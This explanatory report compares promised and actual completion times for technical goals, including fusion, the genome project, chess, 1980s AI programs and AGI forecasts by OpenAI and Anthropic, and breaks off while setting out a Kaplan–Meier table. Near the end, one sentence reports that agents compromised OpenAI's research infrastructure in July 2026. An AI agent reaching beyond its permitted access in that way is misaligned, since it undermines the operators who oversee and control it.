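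Promises about what a machine will do have fared worse. In the early 2000s a panel advising US intelligence agencies set 2007 as the date for repeatedly correcting errors in a logical qubit. Researchers first did this for both main kinds of error in about 2021. In 2018 Microsoft expected to have a commercial quantum computer based on an exotic kind of qubit within five years. Physicists retracted a central paper on that approach in 2021, and Microsoft had no such computer by 2023. Since 2021 Google has aimed to build a useful error-corrected machine by 2029.

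DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is checking such promises through its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which aims to determine whether any company can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose results are worth more than it costs to run. Companies first describe a complete machine, then spend a year defending their research plan to outside engineers, and finally let government teams test the hardware. In November 2025, DARPA named 11 companies for the yearlong second stage.

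### Did the experts' dates move?

Michele Mosca and Marco Piani have surveyed experts for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, every year since 2019. They ask how likely it is that a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 in a day will exist within various periods. The experts choose from ranges of probability, so each average is also a range. The average for the next ten years was 17% to 31% in the 2023 survey, 19% to 34% in 2024 and 28% to 49% in 2025.

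The ten-year chance should rise each year even if the experts' expected date stays the same, because the window takes in one more calendar year. In the 2025 survey, the 15-year chance was 51% to 70%, which implies that each extra year adds four to five points. The chance rose by only two or three points from 2023 to 2024, so the expected date slipped slightly. The rise of 9 to 15 points in 2025 implies that the date moved closer by roughly one to two and a half years. This calculation is rough because the panel changes from year to year, but the pattern differs from fusion, where the expected date mostly moved later.

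As of October 2026, Pappalardo and colleagues thought breaking RSA-2048 would become a practical test of quantum computers in a few years. In the meantime, they proposed a smaller encryption problem that ordinary computers can already solve. A quantum computer would need about 6,700 cat qubits and 21 minutes to solve it, and would use every component of the full RSA-2048 computation. Solving it would be much better evidence of progress than another record for the number of qubits.

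### Telling the delays apart

The total artificial heart and the quantum computer are both decades-old goals that remain unfinished, but the delays have different causes, so a forecaster should draw different conclusions from them.

| Cause of delay | Example | What an observer sees while waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A substitute takes the demand | LVADs and transplants | Money and users move to another product |
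| People redefine the finish | Artificial hearts as a bridge to transplant | Claims of success that omit part of the original goal |
| A hidden requirement appears | Materials that blood tolerates | The device does what its designers specified, and still fails |
| The threshold is far away | Quantum error correction | A known gap keeps shrinking but is still large |

When the FDA approved the AbioCor artificial heart in 2006, the head of the National Institutes of Health said in NIH's *FDA Approval of First Totally Implanted Permanent Artificial Heart* that the institute's long commitment had helped make the dream "a reality". That was true if the dream was a heart with no hoses, but not if it was a heart that people could live with for years. An observer can catch this kind of redefinition by writing down the original goal and checking each announcement against it.

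Substitution is also fairly easy to see, because budgets and sales are public, but it makes it harder to judge how hard the original goal was. LVADs drew money and patients away from the total artificial heart after the 1980s, so the slow progress since then is weaker evidence about how hard the engineering is than equally slow progress over the same number of well-funded years would be.

Hidden requirements are hard to recognize in advance. James Shannon, the director of the National Institutes of Health, said in 1966 that a full-scale artificial heart program was premature, and in 1969 a task force named materials as the most serious technical problem. But the clearest evidence came from patients, who had strokes even though the AbioCor heart restored normal blood flow, as a pump should. When a system passes its tests but fails in use, the tests probably left out something important.

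Delays are easiest to forecast when the goal is a distant threshold, because a forecaster can measure both the current position and the target. But the target may be incomplete. The hourly bursts of errors in Google's quantum computer, for example, could turn out to be an engineering nuisance or a sign of a requirement that the target leaves out.

Quantum computing may also face a substitute. In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. If everyone switches to them before a quantum computer can break RSA, that ability will be much less useful. The demand for simulating molecules and materials, Feynman's original purpose for quantum computers, would remain.

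AI shows some of these signs. People are redefining the goal, since executives announced AGI in September 2026 without naming a test. Companies are spending more on general systems, so there is little sign of a substitute. That could change if AI became good enough to do most office work with some human help. Companies might then see little profit in automating the last few percent of tasks, and AGI by Davidson's strict definition could be late for the same reason as the total artificial heart.

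It is harder to say whether AI has a hidden requirement or a distant threshold, because AGI has no target number and Astra's uneven scores would fit either explanation. The change in scores from one model to the next is better evidence. If the weak scores rise steadily, the remaining progress probably just takes time and effort. If they stall while the strong scores approach 100%, or if they rise but companies still can't trust the systems with the work, then the systems lack something that the tests for the strong skills don't measure.

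## Goals with exponentially cheaper inputs: genomes, protein structures and chess

Fusion power, cancer research and the artificial heart all fell far behind schedule. The Human Genome Project finished two years early, even though it had done less than 3% of the sequencing when it was more than halfway through. Reading DNA was getting much cheaper every year, as computation was for chess programs, so a forecaster who judged progress only by the years elapsed would have been badly wrong. But cheaper inputs don't always help, since drug companies also had cheaper DNA sequencing and for decades produced fewer and fewer new drugs per dollar.

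### A project that was 3% done

The human genome is a string of about 3 billion chemical letters, called bases. In the 1990s a machine could read only 500 to 800 bases at a time, so laboratories cut the DNA into fragments, read each one and used the overlaps to put them in order.

In 1988 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences proposed a 15-year human genome project costing about $200 million a year. Work began in 1990 and was due to finish in 2005. American spending rose from $87 million in 1990 to $437 million in 2003, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget*. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, put the cost of the whole project at $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, against a planned $3 billion. Most of that paid for maps, new technology and sequencing the genomes of other organisms. The first rough draft of the human sequence cost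 about $300 million.

JASON (1997), a review by a group of scientists who advise the US government, reported that laboratories in the Human Genome Project had finished 80 million bases by November 1997, or 2.7% of the genome, half of them in the previous six months. To finish on time, the laboratories would have to average 400 million a year.

The table shows how the finished share of the genome grew, using later counts from Collins (1999), in *The Sequence of the Human Genome*, Strategic Genomics' *Methods* and NHGRI's *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Announces "Working Draft" of Human Genome* (2000). (The National Human Genome Research Institute, or NHGRI, led the American effort, and Francis Collins was its director.) The last column gives the year the project would have reached 92%, its eventual stopping point, if laboratories had continued at the pace they had kept since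 the previous count.

| Date | Finished bases | Share of genome | Straight-line date for 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | 80 million | 2.7% | 2031 |
| October 1998 | 180 million | 6% | 2022 |
| September 1999 | 429 million | 14% | 2008 |
| March 2000 | 571 million | 19% | 2007 |
| June 2000 | About 720 million | 24% | 2004 |
| April 2003 | About 2.8 billion | 92% | Reached |

A straight-line forecast made in 1997 would have missed the finish date by 28 years. A forecast based on the average pace since 1990 would have been far worse, putting the finish in the 2200s.

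An exponential curve would also have given the wrong date, because such forecasts depend heavily on growth rates, which are hard to estimate from a short record. The total had doubled in six months, and if it had kept doubling at that rate, the project would have reached 92% in the middle of 2000, almost three years too early. In fact it doubled about once a year. The six-month figure also depended on a May 1997 count by Jared Roach, a graduate student who kept a public tally. His website, Strategic Genomics, lists that count as the one he trusted least.

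People close to the work did better. Strategic Genomics' *When will the human genome project be complete?* describes a 1998 bet between Roach and another researcher, Trey Ideker, on how many bases would be finished by the end of 2005. Ideker would pay $1 if the total was below 2.6 billion, Roach would pay $3 if it was above 2.8 billion, and neither would pay if it was in between. If both thought the bet was fair, they considered a shortfall about three times as likely as an overshoot. The total was 2.86 billion, so Roach paid. They were slightly too pessimistic, but they had the right decade at a time when finished sequence covered only a few percent of the genome.

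### Cheaper machines and a rival

Between 1997 and late 2002, the pace of finished sequencing rose at least 17-fold, from about 80 million bases a year to more than 1.4 billion. The cost of a finished base fell from about 50 cents at the best laboratories to under 9 cents, while American funding rose by about 60%. Together, these changes account for roughly a ninefold increase. The rest presumably came from other countries' money and from laboratories moving from mapping to sequencing. Cheaper sequencing therefore explains more of the speedup than bigger budgets.

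Competition is the other usual explanation. In May 1998 Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer launched Celera Genomics, a company that planned to sequence the genome by 2001 and sell access to its data. The public project first worked out where large pieces of DNA belonged, then broke up and reassembled each piece. Celera broke up the whole genome at once, which avoided the mapping but made reassembly harder. It also used the public project's freely available data in its assembly.

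The public project responded by moving its completion date from 2005 to 2003. In February 1999, Collins proposed to bring a working draft forward by 18 months, to the spring of 2000. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, in *The Human Genome Project* (2003), recall that attempts to raise output more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed, and that this plan needed a tenfold rise in a few months. The plan worked, and both sides announced assemblies in June 2000. The public project had produced more than 60% of its sequence in the preceding six months.

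It's hard to say how much of this Celera caused. In 1999 Collins credited new machines, automation and better organization, and didn't mention the company. The 2003 account says the necessary technical advances were already in place by early 1999, but also lists Celera among the reasons for a change of plan. The rivalry probably made laboratories use the new machines sooner. A similar rivalry in 1993 could have done little, because the machines weren't yet on sale.

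### The last 8%

NHGRI has tracked the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome at its centers since 2001.

| Date | Cost per genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million |
| October 2008 | $343,000 |
| January 2011 | $21,000 |
| January 2015 | $4,000 |
| May 2022 | $562 |

The cost halved about every 14 months on average. The sudden fall in 2008 came when the centers switched to a new generation of machines, but the meaning of the figures also changed then. NHGRI explains that from that point they give the cost of resequencing a human genome with the existing sequence as a guide, which is much easier than assembling one from scratch. Wetterstrand and LoTempio remark that the $1,000 genome is really a $1,000 alignment to that existing sequence.

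Almost all of this fall in cost came after the project had ended, and for years it did very little to help finish the genome. The missing 8% was mostly long stretches in which the same letters repeat. If a repeat is longer than the fragments a machine reads, fragments from different copies look the same, so nobody can tell where they go, and reading more of them doesn't help. The cheap machines of 2008 made this worse because they read 75 to 150 bases at a time, while older machines read 500 to 600.

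Sequencing the last 8% of the genome required longer reads. In *The complete sequence of a human genome*, Nurk, Koren and colleagues (2022) combined very accurate reads of about 20,000 bases with less accurate reads of more than 100,000. They produced a gapless sequence of 3.055 billion bases covering every chromosome except Y, which researchers completed in 2023. Even these reads were too short to determine the order of some repeats on three chromosomes, so the team used a model sequence for those repeats.

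JASON had noticed in 1997 that there was little demand for longer reads outside the genome projects, because short reads served most medical and commercial purposes. The market made sequencing cheap, but most of its customers didn't want to finish the genome.

NHGRI's *Why was it so difficult to fully complete the human genome sequence?* (2021) says the last 8% took almost twice as long as the first 92%. By the usual dates it took 19 years against 13, or about one and a half times as long. The Human Genome Project needs two entries in a forecaster's table because its goal changed. Its stated goal, as JASON quotes it, included "ultimately determining the complete sequence", which took 32 years instead of the planned 15, a slippage ratio of 2.1. By 2000 the project had narrowed its sequencing target to the part of the genome outside the long repeats. It met that target 13 years after the project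 began, a ratio of about 0.87.

### Protein structures

Cheap DNA sequencing also produced the data for predicting protein structures, but not the method that finally worked. A gene's DNA specifies a chain of amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment could take months or years.

CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, tests predictions of protein structure fairly by using structures that laboratories have worked out but not published. Teams receive only the amino-acid sequences and submit their predicted shapes. Independent assessors lay each prediction over the real structure and measure what percentage of the amino acids fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter). The main score, GDT, is the average of those four percentages. A prediction that scores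 about 90 is roughly as accurate as a structure determined by experiment.

For the hardest proteins, which have no known relative to copy from, the best predictions in 1994 would have scored only about 20, close to guessing. From 2006 to 2016 the best team's typical score stayed between about 30 and 40, and anyone extending that trend would have expected to wait many more decades for a solution. DeepMind's AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 across all proteins tested, and CASP's organizers declared the problem largely solved for single proteins.

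The inputs grew throughout that plateau. The public archive of known protein structures went from about 3,000 entries in 1994 to about 170,000 in 2020. Cheap sequencing filled other databases with billions of protein sequences, many from microbes that nobody had grown in a laboratory.

Those sequences matter because related proteins tend to keep the same shape even as their amino acids change. Suppose two amino acids touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one larger, the protein may stop working unless another mutation makes its neighbor smaller. So pairs that change together across thousands of related proteins are probably close together in space. Around 2010 researchers learned to separate these direct pairings from indirect ones, which helped raise scores by 2016.

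Using the same kind of evidence, AlphaFold 2 lined up the sequences of related proteins and built a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the target protein. Its neural network passed information back and forth between the alignment and the table, while checking that the distances in the table were consistent with each other (if A is near B and B is near C, A can't be far from C). It then placed the atoms and ran the result through the network again to refine it. The 2018 version had predicted distances and used a separate procedure to find a shape that fitted them.

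Three pieces of evidence suggest that this method, rather than the data or the computation, explains most of the jump from 2018 to 2020:

- Rival teams could use the same public databases, but the typical error in the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström for AlphaFold 2 and 2.8 for the next-best team.
- DeepMind trained it on 128 processor cores for about 11 days, which was modest by the standards of 2020.
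- Researchers who rebuilt the system, under the name OpenFold, trained a version on only about 1,000 protein chains, less than 1% of the usual number. It did about as well as the 2018 AlphaFold.

The method still depended on cheap sequencing. DeepMind found that accuracy fell sharply when a protein had fewer than about 30 known related sequences, and that having more than about 100 added little. Cheaper computation also contributed, since nobody could have trained such a network in 1994.

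Predicting a single protein's shape was only part of what biologists wanted, and several related problems were still open at the start of 2026. AlphaFold 2 gives a likely final shape but doesn't show how the chain folds into it. Many proteins switch between shapes, and some have stretches with no fixed shape. In CASP's 2024 round, predictions of RNA structures were still poor when there was no similar structure to copy, and predicting how antibodies bind to their targets remained difficult. Chemists also can't reliably determine from a good protein structure how tightly a drug will bind to it.

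### Chess

In November 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it from competing. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. The forecast was right about the outcome, but it took almost 40 years instead of ten, a slippage ratio of about 4.

Most of the delay came from waiting for enough computing power. A chess program looks at its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves and so on, and picks the move with the best worst-case outcome. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the work by about 35. Programmers learned early to skip sequences of moves that couldn't affect the choice, which at best cuts the multiplier to about six.

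In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, who helped to build the chess machine Belle, played versions of it against each other and found that looking one move deeper added about 200 rating points. A player with a 200-point advantage can expect to score about 75% in a match. Looking one move deeper took about six times as much work, or 2.6 doublings, so each doubling of computation added nearly 80 points. The gain shrinks as programs get stronger, and common estimates for later programs are 50 to 70 points per doubling.

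Exponential growth in computation produced roughly steady growth in chess ratings, so a straight line would have given a good forecast. The best program of 1967 had a rating of about 1,500, and Belle reached about 2,250 in 1983. Extending that line to 2,800, about Kasparov's level, gives the mid-1990s. In 1990 the inventor Ray Kurzweil noted that computers were gaining about 45 points a year and predicted a win over the champion by 1998. A straight line would not have worked for genome forecasters in 1997, because the number of finished bases they were counting grew exponentially along with the input.

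Simon and Newell had expected progress to come from programs that considered a few promising moves, as people do. From the 1970s on, programs that examined nearly every move did better, and Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Better methods mattered more after Deep Blue. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament at grandmaster level while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, about one ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

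### Drugs that got more expensive

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues published *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. They found that the number of new drugs US regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall in all. They called this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the steady doubling of what fits on a computer chip.

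Expensive tools don't explain why drug research became less productive. According to Scannell's team, methods introduced in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make about 800 times as many drug-like molecules per year. Testing a collection of compounds against a target had become ten times cheaper since the mid-1990s, and DNA sequencing was more than a billion times faster than in the 1970s.

The team suggested four reasons for the decline. A new drug has to improve on all the old ones, many of which are now cheap generics. Regulators demand more evidence after each safety scandal. Companies add staff and spending in the hope of beating rivals. They also put too much faith in testing huge numbers of molecules against a single target.

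The last reason is the most relevant to cheap inputs. Most of the money goes to drugs that fail. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, often because a molecule that works in a dish or a mouse doesn't work in a person. Cheap screening finds more molecules that pass the laboratory test, but it doesn't make the test better at identifying the ones that work in people. In 2016 Scannell and Jim Bosley modeled this process as a series of imperfect filters. They calculated that raising the correlation between a laboratory test and the result in patients by 0.1 could help more than screening ten or even a hundred times as many molecules.

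The decline stopped around 2010. The United States approved 21 new drugs that year and 50 in 2024. Productivity rose much less than approvals because research spending also grew substantially, and 2010 was an unusually poor year. In 2020 Michael Ringel, Scannell and two colleagues argued that the trend had turned, and credited part of the change to better information about which biological targets matter in human disease. Some of that information came from cheap sequencing. A 2024 analysis in *Nature* found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from first human trials to approval if human genetics supported their target. Sequencing began to help once companies used it to choose targets, which was closer to the real difficulty. Some of the recovery came from easier approval routes for cancer and rare diseases rather than better science.

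### When a cheap input brings the goal nearer

A cheaper input brings a goal nearer only while that input is the bottleneck, meaning the thing whose shortage is holding up progress.

Suppose reading DNA takes 90% of a project's budget. If reading becomes a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls to 10.9% of what it was, about a ninefold saving. If reading takes only 10% of the budget, the same improvement saves 9.9%, and making reading free would save only 10%. As reading gets cheaper, it also becomes a smaller share of the budget, so further price drops save less.

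| Goal | What got cheaper | What held it up | Effect of the cheap input |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 92% of the genome | DNA reading | DNA reading | Finished two years early |
| Last 8% of the genome | Short DNA reads | Reads too short to span repeats | Little, until long reads arrived |
| Protein structures | Sequences and computation | Sequences at first, then a method | Necessary but not enough |
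| Chess | Computation | Mostly computation | Steady gains until victory |
| New drugs | Screening and sequencing | Predicting what works in people | Little for decades, then some |

The third column is easy to fill in once the outcome is known, which makes the condition look more useful than it is. To apply the condition in advance, a forecaster has to find out what happens when people get more of the input. Chess programmers could do this in an afternoon by doubling a program's search time. Genome laboratories could see that more machines produced more finished sequence. Protein researchers could add sequences and see the gains level off, but they couldn't have predicted from this when someone would find a better method.

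The forecaster also has to measure progress toward the goal itself. Drug companies that screened more molecules found more promising ones, and laboratories with cheap machines read far more DNA, but new drugs and the last 8% of the genome hardly got any closer. A count of molecules or bases would have missed this. Likewise, before treating the falling price of computation as a reason to expect AGI sooner, a forecaster needs to check that using more of it brings AGI itself closer.

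## Dated goals set by AI programs themselves

AI researchers have set dated goals for their field since the 1950s, and those goals resemble AGI more closely than building a bomb or sequencing a genome does. The boldest came from Herbert Simon, who had forecast a computer chess champion in a quarter of the time it took. He wrote in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. This is a higher bar than Davidson's definition of AGI because it includes physical work.

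No machine came close to fulfilling Simon's forecast by 1985. In December 2026 the forecast is 61 years old, so its slippage ratio is above 3 and still rising. Simon had no program or budget to meet his date, unlike the governments that funded AI in the 1980s.

### Two programs of the 1980s

Japan's trade ministry launched the ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1982 and eventually gave it about ¥54 billion (roughly $400 million). The project aimed to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge, hold conversations and understand pictures. Early plans called for a translation program with a 100,000-word vocabulary and 90% accuracy, and for hardware that could make 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences (single steps of the form "if A, then B") a second.

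The hardware arrived roughly on time. By 1992 the project had prototypes with up to 512 processors, and the fastest exceeded 100 million inferences a second, the low end of the target. The project didn't produce the translator or the conversational computer. It relied on logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them, but human language has too many exceptions for anyone to write down. Ordinary workstations had also become so fast that few customers wanted a special machine.

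Good machine translation came from a different method. In 2016 Google began moving its translation service to a neural network that had learned from huge numbers of human translations. Nobody had said how to measure 90% accuracy, so any finish date is approximate. If we use 2016, the goal took 34 years instead of ten, or 3.4 times as long.

DARPA ran the billion-dollar Strategic Computing Initiative from 1983 to 1993, partly in response to competition from Japan. The program funded work on chips, vision, speech and expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists). DARPA also picked one application for each armed service, to force the separate technologies to work together.

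The Army's project was a driverless vehicle that was meant to eventually cross open country. It passed its first road test on schedule in 1985, covering about a kilometer at walking pace, and by 1987 it could do about 20 kilometers an hour on a road. But shadows and mud caused errors in its vision system, and it made only short, slow trips off the road before DARPA ended the project at the end of the decade.

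The Air Force's "pilot's associate" was meant to advise fighter pilots on threats, tactics and failing equipment. It worked in simulators by the early 1990s but never went into service on a fighter. The Navy's battle-management system did best, probably because it had the narrowest job. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, an expert system tracked which ships were ready and suggested replacements when one dropped out, which was useful but far short of managing a battle.

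### The driverless-car races

In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015, which the military came nowhere near meeting. When DARPA returned to driverless vehicles, it offered a $1 million prize to whoever could get a robot vehicle across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in March 2004, rather than choosing a contractor and a technical plan as it had before. The best vehicle got a little over seven miles.

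DARPA doubled the prize and ran a 132-mile race in October 2005, and this time five vehicles finished. The winner, Stanford's Stanley, used lasers to find smooth ground just ahead, then learned to recognize similar ground farther away in its camera images, so it could see far enough to drive fast. Stanley did this learning as it drove, whereas the vehicles of the 1980s had relied mostly on rules written by their engineers. In November 2007, six vehicles completed a race through mock city streets with other traffic.

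The desert goal took 32 months instead of 13, about 2.5 times as long as planned, counting from February 2003, when DARPA briefed the first teams. Teams met the city race's goal on time. If the desert race also counts as meeting the Army's 1983 vehicle goal, that goal took 22 years instead of ten. This is a generous reading, because DARPA gave the racers their route in advance and most of it followed tracks.

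Several of the leading racers joined Google's self-driving car project in 2009. Its successor, Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

### A brain in ten years

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told an audience in Oxford that it was possible to build a simulated human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union chose his Human Brain Project for one of its largest research awards. The project had a planned budget of more than €1 billion over a decade and spent €607 million.

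Many neuroscientists thought the plan was premature, because nobody knew which details of a neuron a simulation could safely leave out. In 2014 hundreds of them signed a letter threatening to boycott the project, and in 2015 Markram lost control of it. That year his laboratory in Switzerland published a detailed simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat; a human brain has about 86 billion. The project ended in 2023, having produced brain atlases and a shared computing service for researchers, but no simulated brain. Markram's ratio is at least 1.7.

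The test for meeting this goal was also poor. By 2012 IBM had already simulated 530 billion very simple artificial neurons, several times as many as a human brain has, and nobody took the result for a working brain.

### OpenAI's research intern

Today's AI companies set much shorter deadlines, and one has come due. In an October 2025 broadcast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a legitimate AI researcher by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. The Information attributed the same dates to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and said the company expected to meet them. Altman also said in the broadcast that OpenAI's commitments for computing capacity came to about $1.4 trillion.

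On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. Its announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By that definition, OpenAI probably met its target on time. Its researchers' agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer) became more successful between January and July at most levels of difficulty. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

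More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention. This is weak support for the claim about tasks lasting days, though it doesn't disqualify the system, since human interns need help too. OpenAI also reports that its research organization gets 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work people hand over and is little evidence of how many researchers the agents could replace.

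Changes in how OpenAI's researchers get help are more convincing evidence. Several teams used to hold sessions to help researchers with broken experiments, and attendance fell during 2026. Traffic also dropped on one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. People presumably asked their colleagues less because the agents were solving the problems.

The weakness is that OpenAI judged itself. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. In 2025 Altman had said only "intern-level", and a definition published with the result is easy to fit to that result. DARPA's desert race had a clearer test, since each vehicle either crossed the finish line or broke down on the way.

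The March 2028 target is even vaguer. OpenAI wants an automated researcher that can advance AI "under human supervision", but it hasn't said how much supervision the target allows. For now, people set OpenAI's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning is still a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents produce. A reasonable test in 2028 would be whether the AI chooses good experiments and acts on the results for months at a time, with people mostly reviewing its work.

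### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

In March 2025, Anthropic published a summary of its advice to the White House on AI policy, which said "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027." It gave such systems four properties:

- intellectual ability that matches or exceeds a Nobel Prize winner's in most disciplines
- the use of every interface available to a person doing digital work
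- the ability to work through complex tasks on their own for hours, days or even weeks
- control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections

Anthropic's formal submission (2025) was more cautious, saying that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027." The summary's forecast fails if powerful AI has not arrived by about the end of March 2027. The submission's window runs to the end of 2027, and even then its claim would be hard to prove wrong, because it says only that powerful AI "could" emerge.

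*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research in November 2025, is the best attempt to make the forecast testable. It takes powerful AI to mean, at a minimum, AI that can do virtually all AI research and development without human help, and gives this about a 6% chance by early 2027. It then works backwards from March 2027 to find what would have to happen first if progress were reasonably smooth.

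| Date | What Anthropic's forecast would imply |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast; AI completes most day-long engineering tasks |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; AI completes most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; AI completes most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | AI can do virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI can do virtually all AI research and development |
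| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

OpenAI's September report allows a rough check of the schedule, although OpenAI is a different company. Its system handles some tasks of a few days under direction but often needs help with tasks that take most of a day. That places it near the March or June row, three to six months behind schedule. However, Redwood Research itself expected that in early 2027 AI would succeed more often than not at day-long tasks and make research engineering about twice as fast. OpenAI may have reached that level some months early, so Redwood's skeptical forecast could also turn out to be too slow.

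ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. That rate can't be compared directly with the fivefold figure in the table, which covers only engineers' work.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has kept his definition of powerful AI, repeating it in full in January 2026, but his date looks less firm. Semafor summarized the January essay as saying powerful AI could be two years away, which would be early 2028. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. But he hoped for an extra year or two before models reached "critical levels of capability", so he didn't think they had reached them yet.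 In November, he proposed speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI without people, which implies that this had not happened yet.

As of December 5, 2026, Anthropic's forecast is still open, but it will probably fail if judged by the summary's wording and Redwood Research's reading of it. The first property is the closest to being met, at least in mathematics and programming. The forecast is weakest on dependable work over days or weeks across many fields, where Astra also scores low. A lack of money is unlikely to be the reason if the forecast fails. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company has raised $141 billion and has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing.

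Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark added more dates in May 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026). He predicted that people and AI together would make a Nobel-level discovery within a year. His forecast that AI-led businesses would earn millions within 18 months will be the easiest to check. He also said AI might be able to develop its own successors by the end of 2028.

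### Whether the newer dates are better

| Goal | Time promised | Time taken | Slippage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that can do any human work (Simon) | 20 years | Over 61 years, still open | Above 3 |
| Fifth Generation hardware | 10 years | 10 years | 1 |
| Fifth Generation translation | 10 years | About 34 years, by another route | About 3.4 |
| Army vehicle crossing open country | 10 years | About 22 years, on a generous reading | About 2.2 |
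| Desert race | 13 months | 32 months | About 2.5 |
| City race | 18 months | 18 months | 1 |
| Simulated human brain (Markram) | 10 years | Over 17 years, still open | Above 1.7 |
| OpenAI's research intern | 11 months | Just over 10 months | About 1 |
| Anthropic's powerful AI | About 2 years | Not yet due | None yet |
| OpenAI's automated researcher | 29 months | Not yet due | None yet |

The recent record looks better, but it consists of one target, and OpenAI itself judged whether it was met. OpenAI also announced that target, the intern, less than a year ahead, when it could already see how its agents were improving. The nearest match from the 1980s is the Army vehicle's first road test, which was also on time. That program fell behind when it moved to off-road driving, and powerful AI and the automated researcher are more like that stage than like the road test. If OpenAI's 2028 target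 for the automated researcher slipped by as much as the desert race did, it would be met in late 2031.

There is a decent argument that the goal won't slip that much, since AI now helps to build its successors. OpenAI's researchers also depend less on a single technical bet than the Fifth Generation did, because the same systems keep improving at many kinds of work. An estimate of when AGI arrives should also count late success by another route, even if that success doesn't improve the original program's record of keeping its promises. Google's translator, for example, belongs in an estimate of when the world gets good machine translation, although it did nothing for the Japanese ministry's record.

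The newer targets can also slip because a company slows down on purpose. In July 2026, after agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down. A forecaster should still count the calendar time but note any pause alongside it, because a voluntary pause gives little evidence about how hard the goal is.

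## Measuring delays and failures across the cases

The obvious way to use case histories is to average how long the successful projects took. The atomic bomb, the Moon landing, the human genome, protein structure prediction and computer chess took 18 years on average. Adding that to 1956 gives an estimate of 1974 for AGI.

The average is too short because it leaves out unmet goals, which tend to be the slow ones. Suppose people set ten goals in the same year, and the goals will take 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 years. The true average is 55 years. After 50 years, five goals will be finished, with an average of 30 years, and after only 20 years, two will be finished, with an average of 15.

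Counting every unmet goal as a failure is wrong too. People have been trying to build a useful quantum computer for 32 years, so nobody can yet say whether it will take more than 40. It is an open case, meaning one that people have neither finished nor abandoned. All we know about its total time is that it will be at least 32 years. (Statisticians call such a case censored.)

### The Kaplan–Meier method

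Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends and some of the patients are still alive. In 1958 the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published what became the standard method for including data from these patients. An open case counts for as long as it has been observed, then drops out of the calculation.

For technical goals, the method orders the cases by how long they lasted. At each duration when a goal was reached, it calculates what fraction of the goals still under observation just before then remained unreached. Multiplying these fractions up to a given duration gives the estimated share of goals that take longer than that.

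The table applies the method to twelve hand-picked cases, which illustrate it but are not a representative sample. The period for quantum computing starts with Shor's factoring algorithm in 1994, and the period for the genome project ends in 2003, when the project met its narrowed target. Open cases run to 2026.

| Years | Goal | Outcome | Goals in play just before | Share still unreached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
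| 3 | Atomic bomb | Reached | 12 | 11/12 = 92% |
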